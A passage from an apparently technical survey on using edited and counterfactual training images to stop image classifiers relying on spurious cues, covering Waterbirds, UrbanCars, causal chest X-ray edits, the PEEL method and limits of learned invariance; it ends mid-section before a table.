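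On Waterbirds, replacing the 240 mismatched training images with background-swapped copies of other training images, and pairing each copy with its original, raised worst-group accuracy from 78.1 to 81.2 percent. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbour instead lowered it to 52.1 percent, and random pairing lowered it to 26.9 percent, so bad pairs can be much worse than no pairs.

Choosing r is also difficult, because too large a value starts to remove the core feature and too small a value leaves a cue in place. In the simulation, accuracy on data like the training set only fell as r grew, so choosing r by ordinary validation tends to leave cues in. On Waterbirds, choosing r with data like the test set gave a worst-group accuracy of 86 percent.

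The span argument does not hold exactly for a nonlinear network, but matching pairs still helped. With a ResNet-50 and the same 240 pairs, a consistency penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.7 to 87.2 percent. Both figures come from the checkpoint that did best on test-like data, so they are probably somewhat high.

### Edits from an explicit causal graph

Some cues, such as a patient's age or sex, affect the entire image, so there is no region to mask. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) edits these cues in chest X-rays with a generator built around a causal graph, in which the image depends on sex, age, race, lung size and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The generator first infers the features of the patient's image that these variables don't explain. It then sets a new age and sex, keeps the rest fixed and produces a new X-ray. Each patient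 gets 16 versions, one for each sex at each of eight ages from 20 to 90.

Ibrahim and colleagues used these images to test classifiers, not to train them. They made classifiers increasingly biased by age or sex in nine steps and checked whether each measure of error rose at each step. Ordinary loss rose at 6.3 steps on average, while loss averaged over the edited versions rose at 8.7, so testing on the edited images revealed bias that an ordinary test often missed.

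The absolute scores are harder to interpret. When the researchers tested the classifiers on X-rays from a second collection, changing age and sex reversed 14.3 percent of the decisions of the classifier with no added bias and 17.4 percent of those of the most age-biased one. The first figure could reflect real reliance on age and sex, or a generator that sometimes alters the signs of disease. The researchers accept that their measures depend on the generator being realistic and the graph being correct. For instance, they keep lung size fixed when they change a patient's sex. A graph in which sex affects lung size could produce a different X-ray and a different result for the same classifier.

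The same kind of edit can supply training data. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* generates training images by simulating a causal model. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* uses known causal structure to guide a language model that rewrites text, aiming to make predictions independent of the caregiver.

### Who decides what is a nuisance

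All these methods need someone to specify what the model should ignore. Bai and colleagues show why data from a single setting cannot determine this. If one feature causes the label and the label causes a second feature, both features predict the label, and without further knowledge we cannot tell that the second is spurious. They conclude that making a model robust is probably infeasible in this case.

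*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) assumes that an ordinarily trained model has learned the spurious feature, so the feature doesn't have to be known in advance. It uses that model's predictions to select a subset of the data in which the feature no longer predicts the label, then trains a new model on the subset. The assumption is reasonable for digits whose colour is easier to learn than their shape. But if the first model had learned shape, the procedure would remove the link between shape and label, and the second model would learn to ignore the core feature.

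Automated searches for shortcuts still require a judgement about whether an edit changes the label. *UNMASK* (2026) finds candidate shortcuts in text classifiers, removes each one from examples and measures how the predictions change. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, only one of ten candidates appeared to be unused by both classifiers. The method uses a language model to check whether each edited text keeps its original label, so it relies on that model to separate the core feature from the shortcut.

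The knowledge required can be modest. A laboratory with two similar microscopes may not know how their images differ, but it can safely assume that the difference is unrelated to the specimen. It can create the pairs that Bai and colleagues need by photographing a few specimens under both microscopes, without identifying a cue. They suggest doing the same with patients and two X-ray machines, which works only if the patient's condition stays the same. If fluid built up around the lungs between scans, the pair would train the model to ignore the disease.

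## When edits cover only some cues or damage the core feature

Developers rarely know every spurious cue in their data, and some of their edits change the core feature by mistake. A model that learns to ignore one cue may be misled more often by another, and even a small share of examples with a damaged core feature can make a model perform worse than if it had trained on no edits.

### Two cues in photographs of cars

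Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied the effect of fixing one cue at a time using a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car in front of a city or country scene, with a smaller object such as a stop sign or a cow beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as vans and pickup trucks. The background and the object each match the car in 95 percent of the 8,000 training images, independently of each other, so both cues are wrong in only 0.25 percent, or about 20 images.

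The table gives percent accuracy on data like the training set, then the change in percentage points when one or both cues mislead. Group DRO, which puts more weight on the worst-performing group, needs labels for the cues.

| Training | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
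| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Chang and colleagues' edits | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Background and object swaps | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Training with labels for the background alone made the network much less vulnerable to a misleading background, but more than doubled its drop in performance when the object was misleading. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. Both versions still did better than ordinary training when both cues were misleading.

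The two rows with edits show that the kind of edit matters here too. According to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), the version of Chang and colleagues' method in this test painted the car's bounding box grey in one copy and replaced everything outside the box with noise in another. The noise erased both cues, but only the losses from the object disappeared. It is unclear why the background still had an influence. The swaps in the last row used a background or an object from the other class.

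That comparison also changes the network, because Li and colleagues combined the swaps with Last Layer Ensemble. This method trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit and another layer that estimates which kind a new image resembles. They used it because edits can interfere with each other. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

Methods that guess the cue from a network's early mistakes have a related problem. After one epoch, an ordinary network's predictions on UrbanCars agreed with the background 82.6 percent of the time and with the object 60.6 percent. After two epochs, both figures were about 71 percent. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly and then gives more weight to the images it got wrong. Which cue the method fixed depended on whether that initial training lasted one epoch or two. With one epoch, it reduced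 the drop in accuracy from a misleading background to 8.1 points but raised the drop from a misleading object to 13.3. With two epochs, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

On ImageNet, the evidence for this effect is weaker. Many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar one to every test photograph lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. Li and colleagues report that training on texture or background edits made the watermark more influential, with its effect on accuracy for cartons growing from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the increase amounts to three photographs. Across all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark changed by only about half a point.

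### Why fixing one cue can expose another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the pattern with a simple linear model. There are two classes, and every feature points to one of them. If a feature points to the correct class in a share ρ of the training examples, its salience is its log-odds:

s = log( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has a salience of 2.20, and one that is right half the time has a salience of zero. In the model, the features are independent within each class, so their evidence adds up. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each feature an influence equal to its salience. Alavi calls a cue covered if the edits set it at random in every training example. A covered cue is right only half the time, so it loses all its influence.

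The model's decision then depends on a single sum:

margin = s(core) + s(uncovered cues that point to the right class) − s(uncovered cues that point to the wrong class)

The answer is right when the margin is positive. For example, suppose a bird's shape points to the right class 80 percent of the time, the background 90 percent and a watermark 85 percent. Their saliences are 1.39, 2.20 and 1.73. The table shows the margins for images in which the shape points to the right class.

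| Cues covered | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.32 | 0.92 | 1.85 | −2.55 |
| Watermark | 3.58 | −0.81 | 3.58 | −0.81 |
| Background | 3.12 | 3.12 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

When only the background misleads, the uncovered model is right because the shape and the watermark together outweigh the background (1.39 + 1.73 − 2.20 = 0.92). Covering the watermark removes its contribution, which lowers the margin to −0.81 and makes the answer wrong. In general, covering a helpful cue turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when the original margin was positive but no larger than that cue's salience.

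Worst-group accuracy never falls as the edits cover more cues, provided that the groups include every combination of cues. The worst group is the one in which every uncovered cue misleads, so its margin is the core's salience minus the saliences of all the uncovered cues. Covering another cue removes one of the subtracted terms. In the example, covering the watermark raises the lowest margin from −2.55 to −0.81.

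This guarantee is limited. In the example, the model gets one of the four groups wrong without edits and two wrong after edits to either cue alone. Worst-group accuracy is zero in both cases, so a developer who measured only that would miss the sharp decline in accuracy for users whose images fell in the newly failing group.

Edits don't always need to cover every cue, because the model gets every group right once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered cues. A core feature that is right 95 percent of the time has a salience of 2.94, which exceeds the combined 2.77 of two uncovered cues that are each right 80 percent of the time. Developers need the fewest edits when they cover the most salient cues first.

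In the logistic model, mitigating one shortcut leaves the remaining cue's influence unchanged, and errors rise only because a helpful cue has gone. This explanation of the UrbanCars results differs slightly from the paper's title, which says that mitigating one shortcut "amplifies others". Real networks may both lose a helpful cue and rely more on the remaining one. When Alavi trained networks on bird photographs with two cues, covering the background raised the watermark's average effect on the output from 2.6 to 3.3, though the size of that increase is uncertain because the scale of the outputs varies between training runs.

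### How many damaged examples the training can tolerate

A false accept weakens the core feature's link to the label. Suppose the core is right in a share p of the original examples, and a share δ of the edited examples are false accepts in which the core now points to the other class. The core's reliability falls to

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1)

To get every group right, the core must still outweigh the uncovered cues. If R is their combined salience, this holds as long as δ is below

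δ* = ( p − σ(R) ) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))

Here σ(R) is the reliability of a single cue as strong as all the uncovered ones together. If the core is right 95 percent of the time and the edits cover every cue, the tolerance is 50 percent. One uncovered cue that is right 80 percent of the time lowers the tolerance to 16.7 percent. A second such cue raises σ(R) to 94.1 percent and lowers the tolerance to about 1 percent. With a third, the model fails even when every edit is perfect. Good coverage and careful checking can therefore partly substitute for each other.

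An uneven mix of classes reduces the tolerance further, because the model learns to favour the common class and the core feature has to outweigh that preference as well as the uncovered cues. When the edits cover every cue and the core feature is almost perfectly reliable, the tolerance equals the share of the rarer class.

In an extreme case, a single bad example can make a model misclassify an entire group. Suppose that every landbird in the training data has a forest behind it and every waterbird has water. The edits are meant to change only a watermark, but one of them accidentally turns a woodpecker in a forest into a duck and keeps the label "landbird". A model that fits this example and ignores the watermark must also misclassify a real duck in a forest. In one simulation, a single wrongly accepted edit among 1,000 examples brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

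The collapse happens only if the training data contains no genuine counterexamples. One correctly labelled duck in a forest would keep the core's weight from vanishing altogether. A penalty on large weights also helps, because it makes the model less likely to fit a single odd example. In the same simulation, a moderate penalty allowed up to 0.5 percent false accepts, and a stronger one allowed up to 3 percent.

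The formulas closely matched simulations when every training input was edited. Logistic regression differed from the margin rule in 0.39 percent of 7,680 cases, all near ties. Editing only half of the inputs left the covered cues with some influence and sharply reduced the tolerance, which fell from 24 percent to 6 percent in one setting with three of five cues covered.

### Birds with a watermark

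To test the theory on photographs, Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with a second cue, a "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark. The watermark matched the bird's class in 90 percent of the training images, and the background matched it in 95 percent, as in the original. The table gives the percent accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 over five runs. Some values in the background row combine reported accuracies with reported changes.

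| Cues edited | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 with background edits, 85.8 with watermark edits and 98.2 with both. (Alavi takes the lowest group in each run before averaging, so these figures can be slightly below those in the table.) As predicted, editing one cue also made the other more harmful. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on images with a misleading background, and covering the background lowered it by 3.8 points on images with a misleading watermark.

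Two versions of CLIP showed the same pattern. In tests of six networks, larger ones were generally more robust without edits, but even the best reached only 85.4 percent accuracy in the worst group. Editing both cues raised every network above 97 percent.

Alavi then damaged some of the edited images by replacing the bird with a bird from the other class while keeping the label. The next table shows worst-group accuracy with and without a consistency penalty.

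| Share of false accepts | Background edits, with penalty | Background edits, no penalty | Edits to both cues, with penalty | Edits to both cues, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 93.0 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 63.4 | 69.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| 10% | 45.7 | 60.5 | 85.9 | 96.9 |
| 20% | 16.5 | 42.2 | 78.9 | 86.6 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 19.4 | 78.9 | 79.0 |

Having 5 percent false accepts cut accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 percent when the edits covered only the background, slightly below training without edits, but lowered it by only 1.4 points when they covered both cues. The scores of 78.9 percent appeared because the network had begun to call every bird a landbird. Every group in this experiment contains all the test birds, and 78.9 percent of them are landbirds, so these scores don't indicate partial success.

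The consistency penalty made false accepts more harmful, which makes sense because it trains the network to respond the same way to a gull and the woodpecker that replaced it. Augmentation alone did almost as well when every edit was good, so it looks like the safer choice when developers can't check their edits carefully.

### Cues that the edits leave out

A harder test used small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each cue matched the class 95 percent of the time, so it was a more reliable predictor than what the network could learn from the animals. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch was 99.2 percent accurate on similar data but 0 percent in its worst group.

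Covering only some of the cues barely improved worst-group accuracy here. It averaged 0.1 percent with one cue covered, 0.7 with two and 6.3 with three, then jumped to 70.9 with all four. This fits the theory, since any one of the cues was enough to outweigh the animal. A developer who stopped after three cues would have accepted most of the drawbacks of invariance and gained little of the benefit. Covering a helpful cue while another cue was still misleading lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average.

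Alavi then added four more cues but edited only the original four. The network became fully invariant to the edited cues, with perfect accuracy on images where only those cues were misleading, but more vulnerable to the unedited ones. On images where only the unedited cues were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7 to 47.3 percent.

Tests limited to known cues would have missed the decline. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly criticizes common evaluations because they can show that a model avoids particular shortcuts, but not that it uses meaningful features instead.

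### Finding cues and checking the edits

Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), looks for cues that a network still uses. It starts with a list of candidate edits, such as swapping the background or removing a watermark. It measures how far each edit moves the network's class scores and compares this with the effect of edits that should not matter, such as a horizontal flip. It then checks 50 accepted edits of each influential kind, discards the kinds with too many false accepts, and retrains the network on the rest. The process repeats until no new edit has a significant effect.

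Measuring scores rather than changed predictions matters when several cues agree. In the experiment with eight cues, altering one of them changed at most 1.3 percent of predictions because the other seven still supported the original prediction. A version of PEEL that counted changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs, while the version that used scores found all eight in every run.

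PEEL reached 94.1 percent worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars with exact edits to both cues, compared with 20.0 percent for ordinary training, and no combination of misleading cues lowered its accuracy by more than 2.1 points. PEEL used one ordinary classifier, so separate final layers like those of Li and colleagues are not always necessary. Their argument about interference may still apply to edits such as style transfer, which change much of the image at once.

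Checking the edits raised worst-group accuracy on the birds with watermarks from 85.6 to 98.2 percent. But the bad edits were easy to catch, because they all came from one kind of edit that replaced the bird every time. Finding no errors among 50 edits shows with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below 5.8 percent, and a rate of 5 percent was enough to ruin the bird classifier when the edits left one cue uncovered. Ruling out a rate of 3 percent would require checking about 100 edits without finding an error, and far more if a few errors turned up.

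PEEL also produces an upper bound on the error rate for edited inputs. In simplified form, leaving out the allowances for sampling error, the bound is

error on edited inputs ≤ error on ordinary inputs + (share of predictions that accepted edits change) / (1 − share of false accepts)

The bound held in every test on the birds, though it was loose, at about 8 to 9 percent when the measured error was under 2 percent. It applies to one edit at a time. In one simulation, the bounds for two edits added up to an error of 52 percent, but applying both edits together made the model wrong every time. The bound also doesn't cover cues that the edits don't change.

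### Generated edits that fail to change the cue

The results so far used exact edits, which were possible because Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts. Developers with ordinary photographs have to generate their edits. In another version of the method, language and vision models compared images that were difficult for a network with images it classified confidently, then suggested cues that might explain the difference. An inpainter made the edits, and another model checked them. The table gives worst-group accuracy from three complete runs.

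| Dataset | No edits | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds, easier split | 55.1 | 73.2 | not available |
| Dog breeds, harder split | 34.1 | 46.5 | not available |
| Blond hair in portraits | 44.8 | 42.8 | not available |

Generated edits improved on ordinary training for five of the six datasets but stayed well behind exact edits wherever both were available. Accepted edits more often left the cue unchanged than altered the object. In tests of the suggested edits, only 14 to 43 percent of those accepted changed the type of background, though this somewhat understates the editor's success because some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, were not meant to replace the background. Altered objects were not the main reason for the gap, since they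 appeared in at most 0.3 percent of the edited training images for birds and cars, where Alavi could check against the true masks.

The margin rule can be used to roughly estimate the effect of such failures. Suppose a background matches the label 95 percent of the time, and an edit meant to randomize it is applied to every image but works on only 30 percent of them. The background's reliability falls to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5 percent. This reduces its salience from 2.94 to 1.48, so the background keeps about half of its influence.

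Protecting the object contributed to these failures. An editor that could redraw the whole image altered the bird or car in at least three quarters of attempts, and so did between 38 and 81 percent of the edits that passed the automatic check. Restricting the inpainter to the area outside the object almost eliminated this damage, but the new background was often much like the old one. No editor could reliably add or remove the watermark.

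The portraits were harder still because the label (hair colour) and the cue (gender) both affect the area around the face. In one run, the check rejected the direct edits to gender because it flagged a third of them as changing the person or the hair colour. It kept an edit that added or removed beards, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0 percent. The other two runs kept no edits.

Searching automatically for edits that change a network's prediction can make a checker more likely to accept damaged images. Alavi trained a network to produce prediction-changing edits and used CLIP to reject any that altered the object. The editing network learned to paint over the object, and CLIP accepted 79 to 92 percent of the damaged images. Removing the core feature is an effective way to change a prediction, so the search tends to produce damaging edits that the checker misses.

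*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the view from which an X-ray was taken predicted fluid around the lungs in the training data. Adding generated copies with a different view made a classifier less dependent on the view without reducing its ability to detect the fluid. The comparison methods used the same number of training images, and the test images came from a different generator, so neither extra data nor fitting one generator's quirks explains the improvement. The experiment covered only one known cue and did not test whether the classifier came to rely more on others.

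### Where the predictions failed

Several of Alavi's predictions did not hold in deep networks. According to the margin rule, covering a helpful cue should make no difference to a group whose misleading cues are all covered already. In the cat and dog experiment, such groups lost 8.5 points on average, and 24.5 points when the edits covered the last remaining cue. The rule applies only to images whose core feature indicates the right class, but some dogs look like cats in a small, blurry photograph, and the model had needed the helpful cues to classify those images correctly.

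Worst-group accuracy also fell in two of the 32 steps that added one cue to the coverage, but each time it started near zero and fell by less than a point. False accepts reduced accuracy gradually, with no sharp threshold. On the birds, Alavi's preregistered thresholds of 10 percent with one cue covered and 50 percent with both were far too high. Allowing for the smaller number of waterbirds lowered them to 3 and 21 percent, close to where accuracy collapsed. Since Alavi made that correction after seeing the results, it needs a test on new data.

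The average saliences in the bird photographs don't predict failure for any group, because the bird outweighs the background and watermark combined. The losses came from individual birds that were hard to recognise. For these networks, the theory predicted the direction of each change much better than its size.

Editing only half of the images lowered worst-group accuracy on the cats and dogs from 70.9 to 40.3 percent with all four cues covered, but made almost no difference on the birds with both cues covered (98.0 against 98.2). Pretraining had probably already given the bird network good features for recognising birds. Retraining only the last layer brought its worst-group accuracy to 95.7 percent, compared with 19.0 for the cat and dog network. Covering every cue can make the core feature the only useful one, but a network with frozen features can't use that feature unless it has already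 learned it.

The theory also assumes that cues are independent within each class, as they were in all of Alavi's image experiments with exact edits. Under that condition, the effects of single cues on the cat and dog network predicted its accuracy almost perfectly when several cues were misleading (R² = 0.996). Cues in ordinary photographs often occur together, as forests and dim light do, so adding their saliences would count some of the same evidence twice. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts in transformers, says the effects of interactions between shortcuts are unknown. It suggests that combining a weak shortcut with a strong one may make a model rely less on the strong one, which the additive rule would not predict.

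## Invariance that stops short and invariance that goes too far

Even when edits vary the right cue and keep every label correct, a model can learn the wrong invariance. It may ignore the cue only in images that resemble its training data, or it may also ignore changes that alter the label. Much of the evidence concerns shifts and rotations, because researchers can apply these exactly and compare the results with networks that are invariant by design.

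### A shift of one pixel

Convolutional networks should cope well with shifted images because they apply the same filters at every position and their training usually includes randomly placed crops of each photograph. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six pretrained networks by shifting 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and recording how often the top prediction changed.

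Two versions of ResNet-50 sometimes changed their prediction between two images that people could not tell apart. When the photographs were cropped and resized as in training, one version did this 6 percent of the time and the other 14 percent. When the photographs were shrunk to 100 pixels and placed on a black background, the figures were 20 and 29 percent.

The stability of predictions depended on how closely an image resembled the training data. The black border was not the main cause of instability, since larger photographs on the same background gave more stable predictions. Among ordinary crops, predictions almost never changed for the most typical images but changed nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical. ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are almost all centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit every shifted copy of them without learning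 to classify a small terrier in a corner.

Adding more shifted images to the training data helped mainly with images prepared in the same way. On CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss trained one network on photographs shrunk and placed on a black background, and another on photographs that were enlarged and cropped. Each network became more stable mainly over the range of sizes it had trained on.

The architecture doesn't supply the missing invariance, because most convolutional networks subsample, for instance by keeping only every second value of a layer's output. A detector that responds only when a bill is exactly at its centre will then find bills on even-numbered pixels and miss those on odd ones. Blurring before subsampling helps, but later steps can undo the benefit. For example, blurring and subsampling might turn a dot into the values 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same dot one pixel along into 1, 6,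 1, 0. Both sets add up to 8, but if the network then discards everything below 5, the totals become 0 and 6. Networks with this kind of blurring still changed their prediction for about 15 percent of the shrunken photographs.

A small network without subsampling was exactly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as one with subsampling (around 80 percent on CIFAR-10). Omitting subsampling is impractical for large images because it requires more computation.

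### Why a low average error is not enough

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, explain why augmentation can fall short. Let G be a set of edits, such as the four quarter-turns of an image. Augmentation minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ average over g in G of ℓ(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)

This is an average error over the training images and their edited copies. A model can make it very small by giving the right answer on each of those images, and the formula does not constrain how the model responds to rotations of any other image.

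Linear models are an exception if they meet two conditions. The loss must be strictly convex, which here means that only one set of weights is best. The edits must also act linearly and form a group, meaning that any two of them combine into another edit in the group and each can be reversed. If the edits are rotations, for example, rotating the best weights leaves their average loss unchanged, because the average already covers every rotation. Since only one set of weights is best, the rotated weights must equal the original ones, so the model is invariant. This argument does not apply to neural networks, which can have many equally good sets of weights.

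Lyle and colleagues showed this failure by training small networks on either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, rotated in quarter-turns. On new images from the collection a network was trained on, its outputs varied little with rotation. But as the digit network's outputs became less sensitive to rotation on digits, they became more sensitive to it on clothing.

They recommend averaging the model's outputs over all the edits when it is used:

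f°(x) = average over g in G of f(gx)

Rotating x only changes the order of the terms in the average, so the average is exactly invariant for any input. If rotation is irrelevant to the task and the loss is convex, averaging never increases the expected loss. It does require running the model once for every edit. A similar method for Waterbirds would cut out each bird, paste it onto the same fixed set of scenes and average the predictions. That would require a reliable mask for every photograph at test time.

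### Penalties and built-in symmetry

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) compared augmentation with two stronger methods, using networks trained on transformed digits. One method adds a consistency penalty, ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖², on the raw class scores. The other builds the symmetry into the first layer, which applies the same weights in every orientation or position and pools the results.

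In the table, "score change" is the size of the penalty term on test images, so 0 means perfect invariance. "Same features" measures whether saliency maps highlight the same parts of a digit after it moves, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Method | Rotation: accuracy | Score change | Same features | Shift: accuracy | Score change | Same features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
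| Augmentation with penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Built-in symmetry | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 96.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Augmentation alone gave nearly the same accuracy as built-in symmetry, but the network used different features for each orientation. Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The augmented network quickly lost its invariance, even with a slight blend, while the penalised network and the one with built-in symmetry stayed close to invariant. Although the penalised network stayed more invariant than the augmented one, it kept more of its original accuracy only under shifts, not under rotations.

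The penalty also reduced accuracy on rotated digits by 6.1 points, probably because it made the network less responsive to small changes of any kind, including useful ones. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from experiments. A proof for a linear network shows that the penalty cannot increase the network's maximum sensitivity, but the weights in that proof shrink only along the difference between an image and its transformed copy.

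The loss of accuracy is not inevitable. Moskalev and colleagues strengthened the penalty until the saliency maps agreed almost completely, and a milder penalty might have reduced accuracy less. In Alavi's experiments on watermarked bird images, a consistency penalty did not reduce worst-group accuracy when all the edits were good.

### How much invariance carries over

Augmentation looks better in other experiments. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, 2022) trained convolutional networks on digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees and tested them on other kinds of image. They measured how far a network's internal features moved when an image rotated, relative to the usual distance between different images. On these other images, the features of the augmented networks moved much less than those of untrained networks, and only slightly more than those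 of networks with built-in rotation symmetry.

This does not necessarily contradict Lyle and colleagues' results, since they used fully connected networks and measured the variance of the outputs. The choice of measure matters a great deal. Measured by their final predictions, the untrained networks were the most invariant, probably because they respond weakly to any input. A model whose output hardly changes on strange images may be insensitive to them.

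Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, tested 18 transformations, including rotation, blur and hue changes. They trained a separate network on each one, using images of objects pasted onto nature scenes. In the table, 0 means the transformation leaves the network's features unchanged, and 1 means the features of the original and transformed images are as far apart as those of two random images.

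| Test images | Trained with the transformation | Trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects as in training | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Speicher and colleagues conclude that a medium to high degree of invariance remains when the data changes. Invariance carried over almost completely to new objects, but the advantage over ordinary training shrank from 0.27 on those objects to 0.07 on CIFAR-10. The scores also varied widely between transformations.

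Invariance can also fail to carry over between classes in the same dataset. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found that networks were much less invariant on classes with few examples, even when training gave those classes more weight. They improved invariance on the smaller classes with a generative model that learns the irrelevant variation and helps transfer it to them. In a dataset like Waterbirds, where waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images, this is a reason to check invariance on waterbirds separately.

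Varied data may create as much invariance as edits do. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared trained and untrained networks with and without standard augmentation. Most of the invariance they found came from training on ImageNet, and augmentation added only a little invariance to shifts. Training reduced invariance to rotation, which makes sense because most objects in the photographs are upright.

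The next table compares the methods. Its last column concerns edits that turn one class into another.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Effect of a label-changing edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | None beyond the training images and their copies | More training examples | Correct examples can outweigh a few bad ones |
| Consistency penalty | None, but invariance lasted longer in the digit experiment | Tuning, and lower accuracy if the penalty is too strong | Pushes the two classes towards the same output |
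| Averaging over a group of edits | Exact if the average includes every edit | One run per edit each time the model is used | Makes the two classes indistinguishable |
| Built-in symmetry | Exact for edits that fit the pixel grid | A special architecture, often with more computation and memory | Makes the two classes indistinguishable |

Rotating an image by 45 degrees places the new pixels between the points of the original grid. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that this is why the built-in symmetry in their networks weakened from layer to layer. They also point out that changes of background have no known symmetry group, so networks cannot currently be built to be invariant to the background, the main cue in Waterbirds.

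### Ignoring changes that alter the label

An adversarial example is usually an input with a small change that keeps its true label but makes the model err. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) calls this a sensitivity-based example and studies the opposite failure, an invariance-based example, in which a small change alters the true label but not the model's prediction.

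Training a model not to react to irrelevant changes can make it more likely to ignore changes that alter the correct label. Developers often train a model to keep its prediction whenever no pixel changes by more than some limit ε. If ε is small, the model may still react to larger changes that don't matter. If ε is large, the permitted changes may include some that turn a 3 into a 5, and the model learns to ignore those too. No value of ε avoids both problems when irrelevant changes can be larger than ones that alter the label. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by the same overall amount as adding barely visible random noise. They prove that finding a measure of distance without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task.

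To test digit classifiers, the researchers wrote a program that altered each digit to look more like the most similar example of another class. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. When pixels could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 percent of the automatic edits and 88 percent of the manual ones.

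One model was mathematically proven to classify at least 87 percent of the test digits correctly under any change of that size. On the automatic edits, it kept the original label 96 percent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 percent of the time. On the manual edits, it matched people's labels only 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that none of the permitted changes alters the true label.

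Less extreme models had the same weakness. On automatic edits that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 percent for five models designed to resist small changes. These figures come from only a few dozen images, but in a separate series of models, training against larger changes also reduced agreement with people.

All the models scored 99 percent on unaltered digits, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The standard digits are centred and cleaned, and few if any lie between two classes, so a model can be far too invariant and still classify them correctly. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the excess invariance, but models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one. A comparable test for Waterbirds would swap the gull for a woodpecker, leave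 the sea in place and check that the prediction changes.

An invariance that suits one task can also harm performance on a later one. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. They then froze its features and trained a new final layer to identify the pasted objects. The resulting network was 15 percent accurate, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A network originally trained without the pasted objects reached 56 percent.

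### A half-turn applied to 6, 8 and 9

Whether an edit keeps the label can depend on the class. An 8 turned upside down is still an 8, but a 6 becomes a 9. Moskalev and colleagues left the 9s out of their data for this reason.

Suppose that they stay in, that an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9, and that every image keeps its original label. The table shows how often the label in the training data would match what the image looks like.

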